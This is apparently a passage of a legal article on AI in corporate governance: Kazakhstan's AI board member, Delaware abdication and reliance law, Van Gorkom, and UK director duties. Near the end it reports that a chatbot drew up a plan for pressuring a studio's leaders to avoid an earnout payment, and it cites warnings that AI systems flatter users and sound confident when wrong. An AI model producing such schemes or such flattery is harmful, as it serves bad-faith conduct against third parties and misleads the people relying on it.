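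Bondholders and business partners fit neither description, yet they have the most to lose if a court annuls a board decision. The board decides on bond issues, purchases or sales of stakes of 10% or more in other companies, and large new liabilities. Ospanov advises investors who do business with the fund's group to ask for a written promise of compensation, including for lost profits, if a court annuls a decision because SKAI took part. He also suggests that buyers of its securities ask the authorities to confirm that such decisions are lawful.

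The danger would be greater if the government came to regret a deal and wanted a reason to undo it. The natural-person rule would then give the state a way out of its contracts without protecting anyone from the machine's influence. In December 2026 Tokayev assured investors that the fight against corruption at the fund would not affect existing contractual obligations, which suggests he knows they worry about this.

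### A pilot with no clear result

By mid-2026 the official description of SKAI had become more cautious. The national railway company, which Samruk-Kazyna owns, was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong and had to describe its owner to investors. A chapter of the draft listing document, *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, calls SKAI "an additional member on a pilot basis". The stated aim was to improve transparency and the quality of decisions.

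Article 54 makes no exception for pilots, so the new wording does not resolve the legal objection. It might still help in a dispute over the board's decisions, because a court has more reason to uphold what the human members decided if the board is complete without SKAI.

It is hard to tell whether the pilot has worked. On 1 December 2026, 14 months after SKAI's election, the government appointed a new chief executive, Zhenis Kassymbek, and Tokayev demanded far-reaching reform of the fund. Kemelova reports that Tokayev complained of bureaucracy, corruption and ineffective boards. He also called for greater transparency, which SKAI was supposed to provide.

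One of Tokayev's criticisms concerned purchasing, on which SKAI had reported at its first meeting. He pointed out that 57% of the fund's non-competitive purchasing takes place between companies in its own group. The fund writes the purchasing rules, does the buying and checks its own compliance, which he called a clear conflict of interest. A good independent director would have pressed management on this. It is difficult to name anything that SKAI's presence has improved, though it would be unfair to blame it for problems that are much older than it is, and one vote in eight could not have solved them in a year.

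The government must prepare a package of reforms within a month and assess the fund's management by the end of March 2027. Tokayev still wants the fund to lead in adopting AI, so SKAI may well survive the changes.

### How ordinary boards use AI

Most boards that use AI have not given it a seat. In April 2026, Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Birchall, citing *The Times*, says directors and executives use the agent to plan agendas, analyse matters before important meetings and reduce human bias.

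None of this requires a change in the law, since the agent has no vote and the directors remain responsible. But the agenda matters, because a board seldom decides a question that nobody put before it, and the order and length of the items affect how much attention each receives. A chair who always accepts the agent's draft agenda gives up some of her influence over what the board discusses, even if the directors debate every item thoroughly.

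Other boards use AI in ways that make their debates tougher. The head of Diligent, which makes software for directors, told Birchall about executives who rehearse difficult meetings with digital replicas of their colleagues, and about a chief executive who has AI play an activist investor, one who buys shares to press for changes. At a company that makes many acquisitions, a director asks AI to argue against every deal. An objection from AI spares the directors an awkward argument with one another, but they may also find it easier to dismiss than one from a colleague they have to keep working with.

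Joanne McEnteggart works at IQ-EQ, a firm that administers about 30,000 board meetings a year in 25 countries. She told Birchall that boards mostly use AI to summarise papers and tidy up minutes, and that one director she has known for years now asks questions they would never have asked before. She also said that some boards have reportedly used it to break a deadlock. Breaking a deadlock comes much closer to handing over a decision, because the directors have heard the arguments and still disagree.

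Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors at the search firm Odgers, worries that boards will rely on a tool that few of their members understand, and that it will become a new source of groupthink. He asks how a director could test whether an algorithm's answer is right. This is a fair question about predictions for a market or a merger, which may take years to prove right or wrong. It is less troubling for a summary of a board paper, because a director can read the paper to check it.

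Board Intelligence surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, and 49% of the directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions humans should continue to make as AI improves. The company sells AI software to boards, so it benefits if they consider the subject urgent, and a board that is reviewing the question has not necessarily settled it. Still, the answers suggest that many directors no longer assume people will make every decision. The firm's chief executive, Pippa Begg, expects AI to sit in on meetings eventually and to interrupt when directors appear to be making a mistake. She opposes giving it a formal vote, which she calls "a dangerous leap".

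All these people earn their living from boards, and several of them sell the software. Their accounts help show what directors do with AI, but they don't measure whether decisions improved. It is also hard to judge from such sources how much demand there is for replacing directors. One chief executive, half joking, told Diligent's head that he would immediately replace a couple of his board members with AI and asked whether it could cost half as much as they did. He added that he wanted to make them nervous.

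Freebairn says he knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, although this is "very uncommon". Where the law requires human directors, such a vote can only be informal and has no legal effect. Suppose six human directors split three to three on a merger and have agreed to let the bot's vote break the tie. If the bot votes in favour, the merger still goes ahead only if one of the three opponents changes her vote. She would then be approving, as a director, a deal she had just judged to be bad for the company.

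## What a board may delegate and what it must decide itself

Directors who agree to let an AI system break their ties face a problem that Delaware courts dealt with decades ago. In *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), six shareholders had picked eight of a company's directors, a majority of the board, and agreed that all eight would vote the same way whenever seven of them agreed. Otherwise, an arbitrator would decide how the eight voted. The shareholders promised to remove any director who disobeyed. Chancellor Collins Seitz refused to enforce the agreement because directors must use their own best judgment on matters that come before the board.

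Laster (2024), in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, treats *Abercrombie* as the cornerstone of the modern law on abdication. Under Seitz's test, an arrangement is invalid if it takes from directors "in a very substantial way" their duty to use their own judgment on management matters, or substantially limits their freedom to decide questions of policy. The quality of the substitute does not matter, because even an arbitrator or software that was always right would displace the directors. The test concerns the board's legal power, so a court can strike down an arrangement even if the directors who agreed to it were careful and honest.

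### Grimes and the price of taking power back

Boards routinely delegate large parts of their work without approaching this limit. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Grimes v. Donald* (1996) shows how much they can delegate. In 1990 DSC Communications, a Texas maker of telecommunications equipment, signed contracts that made its chief executive, James Donald, responsible for the general management of the company. If Donald judged in good faith that the board was unreasonably interfering with his work, and the board did not correct this, he could treat himself as dismissed. The company would then owe him his salary, which exceeded $650,000 in 1992, for up to six and a half years, plus yearly bonuses and lifetime medical cover. A shareholder, C. L. Grimes, asked the board to cancel these terms. When it refused, he sued, arguing that the directors had given their own job to Donald.

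In the Court of Chancery, Chancellor William Allen accepted that a board may not "either formally or effectively" abdicate its power to manage. DSC's directors had not formally given up any power, since they could still overrule Donald and pay him off. They would have given it up in effect only if the payoff was too large for them to risk. According to Laster, it could reach $20 million. Allen called the clause "ill-conceived" but found nothing in the complaint to suggest that a company of DSC's financial strength could not bear that cost.

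The Supreme Court agreed that the contract was unusual but that the board had not abdicated its authority by entering into it. Every business decision limits later ones. For example, a company that has decided to make bricks is less free to make bottles. If an informed and independent board believes in good faith that a manager is worth an expensive promise, its decision to make that promise is a business judgment.

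A contractual payoff can be large enough to deter a board from using its powers. In *Politan v. Masimo* (2023), a chief executive's contract entitled him to as much as $1 billion if shareholders replaced a third of the board, which meant just two directors. The Court of Chancery let the challenge go ahead because the payment might have stopped the board from nominating new directors. A court would probably judge an exit fee in a contract with an AI supplier the same way, by comparing the fee with what the company could afford.

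The Delaware Supreme Court also held in *Grimes* that a shareholder may bring an abdication claim in her own right instead of through a derivative suit. If she seeks only a declaration that the board had no power to make the arrangement, she can avoid the demand requirement.

### Quickturn and the next board

In August 1998 Mentor Graphics offered $12.125 a share for Quickturn, which made systems for testing chip designs. The offer was about 50% above the market price but 20% below Quickturn's share price that February. Mentor also announced that it would ask shareholders to replace Quickturn's directors. The directors thought the offer was too low and rejected it nine days later.

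Quickturn already had a "poison pill", a plan that makes a takeover prohibitively expensive for the bidder unless the board cancels it. The directors added a clause that barred any board elected to replace them from cancelling the pill during its first six months if doing so would help whoever had backed its election. The directors said they wanted their successors to learn what the company was worth before selling it.

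In *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro*, the Delaware Supreme Court struck down the clause. Section 141(a) requires any limit on a board's authority to be in the charter, and Quickturn's charter had none. Although the clause restricted only one power for six months, that power, negotiating a sale of the company, was fundamentally important to shareholders. The old board could adopt a poison pill and use it while in office, but it could not decide in advance how the next board would use it.

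Like the old Quickturn board, a board that trusts an AI system more than it trusts its successors may have good reasons, but it cannot require future boards to keep using the system. The next board could also challenge such a requirement itself, without waiting for a shareholder to sue. In *Chapin v. Benwood Foundation* (1979), the trustees of a nonprofit corporation had agreed among themselves who would succeed each of them, then went to court to have their own agreement declared invalid, and won.

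### Moelis and the founder's consent

Ken Moelis took his investment bank public in April 2014. The day before trading began, the company signed an agreement that required the board to get his written consent before taking any of 18 kinds of action, including borrowing more than $20 million, paying a dividend, adopting a budget, appointing or removing senior officers, merging, and renaming the company. The board also had to recommend his candidates for a majority of its seats. By 2024 he owned about 6.5% of the equity and held 40.4% of the votes, but he still had the consent rights. A pension fund that owned shares had sued in 2023.

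The company argued that every contract limits a board. A company that promises to buy all its fuel from one supplier cannot buy from another, and nobody considers that an abdication. If the court struck down Moelis's agreement, the company said, it would have no principled way to decide which other contracts to uphold. Laster compared this argument to the old puzzle that concludes heaps of wheat cannot exist because adding a single grain never turns a few grains into a heap. He wrote that courts regularly draw such lines by comparing a new case with clear ones.

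A court tests an arrangement under section 141(a) in two steps. It first asks whether the arrangement is part of the company's internal governance or an ordinary commercial contract. Signs that it is governance are that the other party is an insider, control is the purpose of the deal, the natural remedy is a court order instead of damages, and the company cannot easily end the agreement. No single sign is decisive. Section 141(a) does not apply to commercial arrangements. If the arrangement is governance, the court moves to the second step and applies the *Abercrombie* test.

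The 18 consent requirements, taken together, failed the test. Moelis's lawyers argued that he could only block the board's decisions and that the board remained free to make them, but Laster answered that the directors "can only act freely when they do what Moelis wants." He also struck down the board's duty to recommend Moelis's candidates, though he saw nothing wrong with letting Moelis propose them. He added that most of these terms would have been valid in the charter.

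The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision on 20 January 2026, but only because the fund had sued too late. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, explain that the result depended on whether the terms were void or merely voidable. A void act has no effect, however long anyone waits to challenge it. If the company had the power to act but authorised the act in the wrong way, the act is voidable, and a court may refuse to hear a late challenge. The consent rights were only voidable because the company could have put them in its charter. The fund had waited nine years after the company disclosed the agreement, when the comparable limitation period was three years, and had no good excuse.

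Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) reports that the Delaware Supreme Court did not decide whether the terms were valid. The court therefore neither approved nor rejected Laster's two steps. They remain the fullest account of how to tell abdication from ordinary business, and a judge faced with an AI contract would probably start with them.

Because of the ruling on delay, a shareholder who objects to a disclosed contract that gives board powers to an AI supplier should probably sue within about three years. There may be an exception if the contract gives those powers to the software itself. An act is void only if the company had no lawful way to achieve it, according to O'Connell and Lagoumis's *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* (2026). Section 141(a) lets a charter move the board's powers to a "person or persons".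 If software is not a person, no charter could give it those powers, and the grant might be void however long shareholders waited. The supplier is a company, and therefore a person, so a grant to it is more likely to be voidable. No court has ruled on either kind of grant.

### What section 122(18) now allows

By the time of the appeal, the legislature had changed the law for later cases. Laster's ruling had alarmed companies with similar agreements and encouraged the talk of companies leaving Delaware. *Stockholders Agreements* (2026), a post on a blog for deal lawyers, calls the ruling one of the Court of Chancery's most consequential decisions of the past decade. The Delaware General Assembly's *SB313*, which became law in the summer of 2024, added a paragraph, section 122(18), to the list of things a corporation may do.

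The Delaware Code now lets a corporation make contracts with its current or prospective shareholders, in their capacity as shareholders, "notwithstanding" section 141(a). The corporation may promise them not to take certain actions, or to take them only with the consent of a named person or body. The board must approve the minimum that the company gets in return. The company cannot enforceably promise anything that would be unlawful even in a charter, and the directors still owe their fiduciary duties when they sign. A founder can now get most of what Moelis had by contract, without a shareholder vote on the charter.

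This is of little help to an AI supplier, which is not normally a shareholder. Buying a few shares would probably not help, since the supplier would still be contracting as a supplier. Management contracts that give board-level authority to an officer or agent remain subject to section 141(a).

A founder with consent rights is not acting as a director when she gives or refuses consent, so neither the natural-person rule nor the bar on proxies applies to her. She could run every proposal through an AI system and follow its answer. In practice, that answer would then determine whether the company could borrow, merge or adopt a budget, and the board would have agreed to this by contract. If she controls the company, she owes it some duties, but they do not include forming her own opinion of each budget.

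### Steps that belong to the board

Specific sections of the DGCL assign other decisions to the board. The directors must approve a merger agreement and declare it advisable before shareholders vote. With narrow exceptions, they must also propose any change to the charter and approve any dissolution or sale of substantially all the company's assets before shareholders can vote. Directors alone declare dividends, and they authorise new shares.

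Delaware law limits what a board may delegate even to a committee of its own directors. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a committee must consist of one or more directors. It cannot change the bylaws, and it cannot approve or recommend anything the statute requires shareholders to vote on, except the election or removal of directors. Companies formed before July 1996 follow an older, stricter list of limits unless their boards opt out. Under that list, a committee may declare a dividend or issue shares only if a board resolution, the bylaws or the charter expressly permits it. Since a committee of elected directors cannot approve a merger for the board, an officer or an AI agent cannot either.

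Courts had reached similar results without relying on the committee rules. In *Clarke Memorial College v. Monaghan Land* (1969), a board let its president and secretary decide whether and on what terms to sell all the company's assets, subject to a minimum price. The court held the resolution invalid because the two officers' judgment of what was best for the company might differ from the board's. In *Nagy v. Bistricer* (2000), a board approved a merger and let the buyer set the price after consulting a financial adviser. The court held that the directors had abdicated the decision that mattered most to the shareholders.

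Of the cases in Richards, Layton & Finger's *Recent Decisions of Delaware Courts* (2025), *Sjunde AP-fonden v. Activision Blizzard* (2024) best shows how literally the courts read these steps. In January 2022 Activision, a video game company, agreed to sell itself to Microsoft for $68.7 billion. The day before the announcement, its directors had approved a draft merger agreement that lacked the disclosure letter and the surviving company's charter. The draft also left open whether Activision could keep paying dividends until the deal closed, a question the board delegated to a committee.

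Deal lawyers routinely had boards approve merger agreements that were not yet finished. A Swedish pension fund that held Activision shares argued that this was unlawful, and in February 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick refused to dismiss the claim. The statute requires the board to approve the agreement, so the board must have at least an essentially complete version in front of it. Activision's board had also left one term to a committee, which was a problem because a committee cannot approve a merger agreement or, by the same logic, one of its terms.

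The legislature undid the ruling in about five months, through the same 2024 bill that dealt with *Moelis*. Since 1 August 2024, directors have been able to approve an agreement in "substantially final form", and the parties can leave the disclosure schedules out of what the board must approve. If a court held that some common use of AI in boardrooms breached the statute, companies would surely ask the legislature for a similar change, and they might well get it. But the bill relaxed only the rules on what directors must have in front of them when they approve a merger, and they still have to approve it themselves.

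### Share issues, formulas and outside facts

The legislature has gone further with new shares, which dilute existing owners. Boards once had to price these shares themselves. In *Field v. Carlisle* (1949), a board agreed to swap new shares for shares in another company and let an appraiser set the ratio between an upper and a lower limit. Vice Chancellor Seitz held this invalid because the directors had bound the company before seeing the appraisal. In *Jackson v. Turnbull* (1994), the Court of Chancery rejected a merger price that an appraiser could raise above a guaranteed minimum.

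The legislature overturned both results. A board may now make the price of shares, or what shareholders receive in a merger, depend on "facts ascertainable" outside the document it approves. Those facts can include someone's determination, such as an appraiser's figure, but the document must state clearly how they affect the terms. The Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock* and the sections that follow it apply the same idea to the rights attached to shares, so a dividend rate can, for example, move with a published interest rate.

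In 2022 the legislature also let boards authorise a "person or body" to decide when to issue shares and options, how many to issue and at what price. The board's resolution must fix a maximum number, a period and a minimum price, and the delegate may not issue shares to itself. Before this, a board could let officers grant options to employees but had much less freedom to delegate ordinary sales of stock. A listed company can now let its finance chief sell shares into the market when the price is favourable, without calling a board meeting each time.

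An algorithm fits the words "person or body" badly, because "person" in a Delaware statute generally covers people, companies and partnerships, and "body" suggests a group such as a committee. The section does not forbid the board from instead delegating to the finance chief and letting her follow the software. The board's three limits would then bind her whatever the software recommended.

"Facts ascertainable" is a better fit. A resolution could set the share price at the average of the last ten closing prices less 3%, and it would not matter if a computer did the calculation. A resolution might also adopt the figure that a named version of a model produces from specified data. That case is harder because nobody can say in advance what the figure will be, but the same was true of the appraiser in *Jackson*, whose role the legislature acted specifically to allow. A resolution to sell shares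 at whatever price the agent thinks best is a delegation, and calling the agent's opinion a fact does not state clearly how the price is set. No Delaware court has ruled on any of these kinds of resolution.

### A freight company and its agent

Suppose a Delaware freight company with several thousand lorries and a seven-member board buys an AI agent from an outside supplier. The directors are considering whether to let it do four things.

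One use of an AI agent would be to set a freight carrier's prices, quoting a rate for each load and changing it hourly with fuel costs and demand. Section 141(a) requires the board to direct the business rather than conduct it, and DSC's board lawfully gave its chief executive far more authority than this. No court has specifically approved a pricing agent, but it is hard to see what the objection would be. The directors' duty of oversight, known as the Caremark duty, would still require them to watch for trouble, such as the agent learning to match rival carriers' rates.

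The board might also let the agent spend up to $50 million a year on lorries and depots, while the board keeps the right to withdraw that authority at any time. The closest case is *Canal Capital v. French* (1992), in which a board hired an outside firm to manage the company's investments. A shareholder called this an improper delegation and lost, because the board could cancel the contract at any time. The freight company's arrangement would very probably be lawful for the same reason. The cap also helps, but is less important than the right to cancel. In *Clarke*, a minimum price did not make the resolution valid, because the officers could commit the company to selling everything it owned.

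Kahl, who applies these cases to automated systems, accepts that directors may delegate operations but argues that they must keep responsibility for the criteria by which the company acts and sets its priorities. On this view, the freight company's board would have to decide the purpose of the agent's spending, such as growth, lower emissions or a quick return, as well as its limit. Allen similarly wrote in *Grimes* that the board must set the company's goals, approve the plans for reaching them and monitor progress. This is sensible advice for a board, but as a rule of law it goes beyond what courts have enforced in these cases, since no Delaware court has yet relied on vague criteria to strike down a delegation that the board could cancel at will.

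The third plan, to give the agent control of all strategy for five years with no right to override it, would probably fail. *Quickturn* struck down a six-month limit on one power, and this plan covers nearly everything the board does for ten times as long. The plan also resembles the contract in *In re Bally's Grand* (1997), which gave a management firm "uninterrupted control" of a company's only asset, a casino. The company's board could refuse to approve the budget only on reasonable grounds, and it could end the contract only after a lawyer advised that its fiduciary duties required this. The Court of Chancery allowed the challenge to proceed, mainly because the lawyer's opinion would replace the board's.

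The supplier could reasonably argue that it is an outsider selling a service for a fee, so its contract might count as commercial under Laster's first step, and section 141(a) would then not apply. It could add that "no right to override" only means that the company must pay damages if it switches the agent off early. If those damages were modest, the case would resemble *Grimes*, because the board could still act if the company paid. But the casino's managers were also outsiders selling a service, and Laster counts their contract as governance. If the supplier held the only means of switching the agent off, or could get a court order to keep it running, the board would have lost its power entirely. No court has decided such a case about software.

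The company could try to put the five-year plan in its charter, which would need a shareholder vote. It would then face the unsettled questions of how much power a charter can take from a board and who counts as a person. In *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a charter that let the company's general counsel settle deadlocks on the board, but the case is only a loose precedent because the general counsel was a human being.

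A bylaw that required directors to hear the agent's recommendation before voting on strategy would be much easier to defend than one that required them to follow it, because it would regulate only procedure. In *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court held that bylaws may regulate how a board reaches decisions but may not dictate the decisions themselves. The Delaware Court of Chancery used this distinction in a later case about a founder's consent rights. The founder had promised to consent to any action that all eight independent directors supported at a meeting, and the court had to decide whether that condition was procedural or substantive.

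The answer is clearest for the last plan, which is to let the agent decide whether the company should merge. The statute requires the board itself to approve the merger agreement. A committee could not do it where shareholders must vote, and *Clarke* and *Nagy* rule out leaving the decision to someone else. The agent could search for partners, negotiate and draft the contract, and a formula could set the price, but the directors would have to vote on an agreement that was at least substantially final. How carefully they must read it depends on the duty of care, on which *Smith v. Van Gorkom* is the leading case, and on section 141(e), which covers reliance.

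The merger rule, however, binds only the companies that actually merge. A buyer usually creates a subsidiary to merge with the target, and the statute then requires votes from the target's board and the subsidiary's board, but not from the buyer's. A buyer can also purchase the target's shares for cash, without a merger. If the freight company raised its agent's spending cap high enough, the agent could choose a rival, agree a price and buy it through a subsidiary whose directors were two employees willing to approve the deal. Whether the parent's board should have decided the matter itself would then depend on the general words of section 141(a). The board could probably leave the purchase of a small haulier to the agent, but probably not the purchase of a rival of the company's own size. The courts have not said where the line falls between them.

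### Power the board never takes back

The second and third plans differ mainly in the right to cancel. Suppose the freight company chooses the second. For five years, the board receives a quarterly report on the agent's purchases, asks a few questions and lets the agent continue, though it could cancel on any day. During that time, the agent decides where the company has depots and how many lorries it runs, and therefore which customers it can serve.

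As a matter of legal power, the arrangement is as valid at the end of the five years as at the start. Laster said that directors may freely choose to follow a chief executive's advice, and he distinguished this from a contract that prevents them from doing anything else. His test depends on what the board could do. It would be strange if a board lost a power by not using it, and a court that judged boards by how often they used their veto would also condemn those that rarely needed it because they had hired a good manager.

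But the right to cancel may become less useful each year. The planners who chose depot sites leave, and the company does not replace them. Its schedules, leases and loans come to depend on the agent's forecasts. By the fifth year, switching the agent off might throw the company into chaos for a year, and that prospect may deter its directors more than Donald's $20 million would have deterred DSC's. Allen's word "effectively" could in principle cover this dependence. So far, though, courts have applied it to payments that a contract imposed, as in *Grimes* and *Politan*, and not to dependence that developed without one requiring it. A judge could easily treat the freight company like the brickmaker that can no longer make bottles, as a business whose earlier decision has limited its later choices.

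Courts have sometimes treated directors' failure to act as possible abdication. In a 2003 ruling on Disney, the Court of Chancery allowed a claim that the board had left an executive's pay to the chief executive and never acted on it. In *Pattern Energy* (2021), it allowed a claim that directors had let conflicted officers write the document shareholders would rely on when voting, and had not reviewed it before it went out. Both rulings came before trial, and each concerned a particular matter the directors had allegedly neglected. The freight company's board has read its reports and decided each quarter to continue, so a shareholder would have trouble identifying a decision it failed to make.

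A lawyer asked to save the five-year strategy plan would therefore first add a clause letting the board cancel it at any time without a fee. This clause would remove the strongest objection to the plan, and the agent could keep making the same decisions.

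## When directors may rely on advice from AI

Directors who keep every decision for themselves may still vote for whatever an AI system recommends. They have delegated nothing, so the cases on abdication hardly apply. A court would instead look at how they reached their votes, and the directors would probably begin their defence with section 141(e) of the DGCL.

Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code's corporation law fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, or on information, opinions, reports and statements that officers, employees or board committees present to the company. It also covers what "any other person" presents if the director reasonably believes that the subject is within that person's professional or expert competence, and if the company selected the person with reasonable care. The section covers only members of the board, so a chief executive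 who follows a chatbot in running the business cannot use it.

If a board overpays for a rival because an investment bank overvalued it, directors who relied on the bank in good faith are not liable for the bank's mistake. Uebler argues in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* that even directors with a personal interest in a deal should have this defence. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about Disney's board and its adviser on executive pay, the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways for a shareholder to overcome the defence. She can show that the directors did not actually rely on the expert, relied in bad faith, were to blame for a careless choice of expert, or missed something so obvious that the failure was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised.

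### Whether software counts as a person

Mojica (2026), in *AI In The C-Suite*, thinks that AI systems fit none of the section's categories. They are not officers, employees or committees, and in her view, unlike experts, they cannot bear responsibility for an opinion or explain the limits of their methods. She adds that every case so far has concerned information produced by people. The argument from the text is stronger than the one from responsibility, because software fits the word "person" as badly here as in the rules on issuing shares. The statute does not mention responsibility, and reading in that requirement would be odd when directors may rely on reports from junior employees who could never pay for a mistake.

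California's counterpart, section 309(b) of its Corporations Code, lists officers and employees, then "counsel, independent accountants or other persons", then committees. A post on JD Supra argues that AI might fall into the second group because the code defines "person" loosely, but that is a weak basis for a director's defence. California also requires a director to believe that the officers and employees she relies on are reliable and competent, while Delaware's test of competence applies only to outsiders.

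A board could try to avoid the problem by treating the AI's supplier as the adviser, since a company is a legal person. This would work if the supplier studied the question and gave an answer in its own name, as a consultancy does when it values a business with its own software. It would work badly for a general chatbot, because the developer has not considered the merger or given anyone an opinion on it.

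The section also protects reliance on "the records of the corporation", most of which software has kept for decades. A director may therefore rely on the cash balance in the company's accounts even though no human added it up. But a forecast of next year's sales does not record anything that has happened, and saving it in the company's files probably would not make it a record.

Directors who consult AI privately are in the weakest position. The statute refers to material presented "to the corporation" by someone selected "by or on behalf of the corporation". A director who pastes her board papers into her own chatbot account meets neither condition. Many directors seem to use AI in roughly this way.

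### An officer between the board and the machine

Mojica also asks whether the section covers a director who relies on a human expert who relied on AI. A post on Mondaq suggests that it can. Because AI is not a person, the board must rely on the people who use the system and validate its output. Davison (2026), in *AI in the boardroom*, reports similar advice from South Africa, where the forensics specialist Elani Vogel recommends that a human expert who understands the model's limits confirm its answers before the board considers them.

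The text of section 141(e) fits this approach fairly well. If a finance chief presents a model's forecast as her own view, it is an officer's report, and the section requires only that directors rely on it in good faith. But directors who know that she forwarded the forecast without checking it are not really relying on her judgment, and a court might well find that they lacked good faith. Referring the forecast to a committee of directors would not help much. The rest of the board could rely on the committee's report, but the committee's members would still face the question of whether they could rely on the forecast.

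The person who passes the AI's advice to the board therefore has to check it. This may become harder as the systems improve, because when a model's advice about a foreign market goes beyond what a finance chief knows, the finance chief can check the arithmetic and sources but perhaps not the judgment. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) adds that directors must reassess their reliance from time to time. They would have particular reason to do so whenever the supplier changes the AI model, because the advice may no longer come from the system they selected with reasonable care.

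No court has ruled on how section 141(e) applies to AI, so these readings remain arguments. They matter less than some commentators suggest, because the section is a defence, and directors do not breach a duty merely by falling outside it. Directors consult share prices and newspapers all the time, for example, though these are not persons. The business judgment rule would still protect the board even if section 141(e) did not.

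Better Boards' *AI in the Boardroom* (2026) quotes the Yale scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. On the usual reading of section 141(e), a Delaware board that replaces its bank with an AI system loses some legal protection, because the section doesn't protect it for relying on the AI.

### Two hours at Trans Union

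*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) is the best-known case of a board that decided without informing itself. Trans Union, a Chicago company that leased railway wagons, had more tax credits than it could use, and its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, was close to retirement. In September 1980 he proposed that the financier Jay Pritzker buy the company for $55 a share, when they were trading at about $38. Van Gorkom had not worked out what Trans Union was worth. His finance chief, Donald Romans, had calculated only whether the company's cash flow could repay the debt from a buyout at $50 or $60 a share.

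Pritzker made his offer on a Thursday and wanted an answer by Sunday. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for the Saturday without announcing its subject, and nine of the ten directors came. He spoke for 20 minutes and did not mention that he had suggested the price himself. The merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study it, and the directors had no written valuation. Romans told them that $55 was at the low end of the fair price range, and nobody asked him why. A lawyer warned them that shareholders might sue if they refused the offer. After about two hours they approved the sale. Van Gorkom signed the agreement at a party that evening, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

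The shareholders approved the merger by a large majority. The Delaware Supreme Court nevertheless held, by three votes to two, that the directors had been grossly negligent. They had not found out how Van Gorkom arrived at the price or what the company was worth, and there was no emergency to excuse their haste. The premium over the market price did not prove that the offer was fair. The directors had also failed to give shareholders all the material facts before the vote. The court held them personally liable for any amount by which the fair value of the shares exceeded $55, and sent the case back for a judge to determine that value.

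The directors had relied on section 141(e), and much of today's advice about AI comes from the court's answer. The court held that an officer's oral report can qualify, but it must be pertinent to the decision and deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". Van Gorkom's presentation did not qualify because he did not know the essential terms of the agreement he was describing, nor did Romans's remark, because he had never valued the company. A finance chief who passes on a forecast she does not understand is in much the same position as Van Gorkom, and her title would not protect directors who relied on her.

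On that Saturday, a current AI system could have summarised the agreement, valued the company under several assumptions and listed other possible buyers within minutes. The directors would have known more, and they would also have had a thick file to show a court, whether or not they had read any of it. After the ruling, boards protected themselves by buying fairness opinions from investment banks. AI can produce similar analysis for almost nothing, so judges who assess care by counting documents and advisers may learn less from the count than they used to.

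The Trans Union defendants settled for $23.5 million. Insurance paid about $10 million, and the buyer's side paid most of the rest. The ruling still alarmed directors and their insurers, and in 1986 the Delaware legislature authorised the exculpation clauses that most large companies now have. With such a clause, the Trans Union directors would have owed no damages for the way they prepared. *Van Gorkom* remains good law, but it is now used mainly in suits to stop a deal before it closes.

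### What a careful board would do

If the freight company's board received an AI system's recommendation to buy a rival for $400 million, the directors would first need to know what management had asked the system. Romans had answered a question about debt, but Trans Union's board treated his answer as if it concerned value. Similarly, if management asked whether the freight company could afford to pay $400 million, the correct answer might be yes even if the rival were worth half that. The directors would also want to know which documents the system received and whether anyone had left out unfavorable ones.

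The directors could test the recommendation by changing its assumptions, for example by raising the price of fuel, and seeing how much the valuation moved. They could also give the system the facts of earlier acquisitions and compare its advice with what happened. This comparison works only for deals that could not have been in the system's training data, since otherwise its advice may be based on how they turned out.

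The board should also hear the case against the purchase. It could use the system to generate those arguments, but a second answer from the same model may repeat the errors of the first. Managers who dislike the deal are probably a better source. At Trans Union, senior managers objected when Van Gorkom told them about the sale an hour before the board met.

Bell (2026), the chief justice of New South Wales, suggests in *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that boards require management to disclose any use of AI in preparing a board paper, how it verified the results and whether it considers them reliable. Bell also warns that AI systems tend to agree with their users and to sound confident when they are wrong. Even experts tend to accept an algorithm's answer over their own doubts, so it would help if each director wrote down a provisional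 view before reading the recommendation.

Finally, directors should record their own reasons for a decision, because a court may see the reasons an AI gave them. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), Krafton, a South Korean games company, had bought an American studio for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. As Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger recount in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, Krafton's chief executive came to think this was a bad deal. His legal team told him that dismissing the studio's leaders for cause would not cancel the extra payment. He then consulted a chatbot, which also answered that the payment would be hard to cancel, but then produced a plan for pressuring the studio. Krafton followed most of the plan and dismissed the leaders. The court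 quoted the chatbot conversations at length as evidence of Krafton's motives and put the studio's chief executive back in charge.

*Krafton* was a contract case and set no new standard for using AI, but it shows how a court might assess good faith. Section 141(e) protects directors who seek advice in order to get the decision right. A director who rejects her lawyers' answer and keeps asking a chatbot until it gives one she likes would find it very hard to call that good-faith reliance. The chief executive also admitted deleting some of the logs, which probably hurt his case.

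Delaware law does not require all of these steps, and a board could omit several without being grossly negligent. Some other countries come closer to requiring them.

### Independent judgment in Britain, Australia and Germany

Section 173 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires a director to "exercise independent judgment". She may take advice, but she must decide for herself whether to follow it. In *Madoff Securities v Raven* (2013), which Bell cites, the High Court said that a director breaches her duty if she lets a dominant colleague manipulate or "bamboozle" her so much that she gives up her responsibilities entirely. Bell thinks AI could do both. A director who automatically votes for a system's recommendation would therefore breach section 173, even if the recommendation is good. The section makes an exception for conduct that the company's constitution authorises, so directors might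 not breach it if the constitution required them to follow a system. They would still owe the separate duty of reasonable care.

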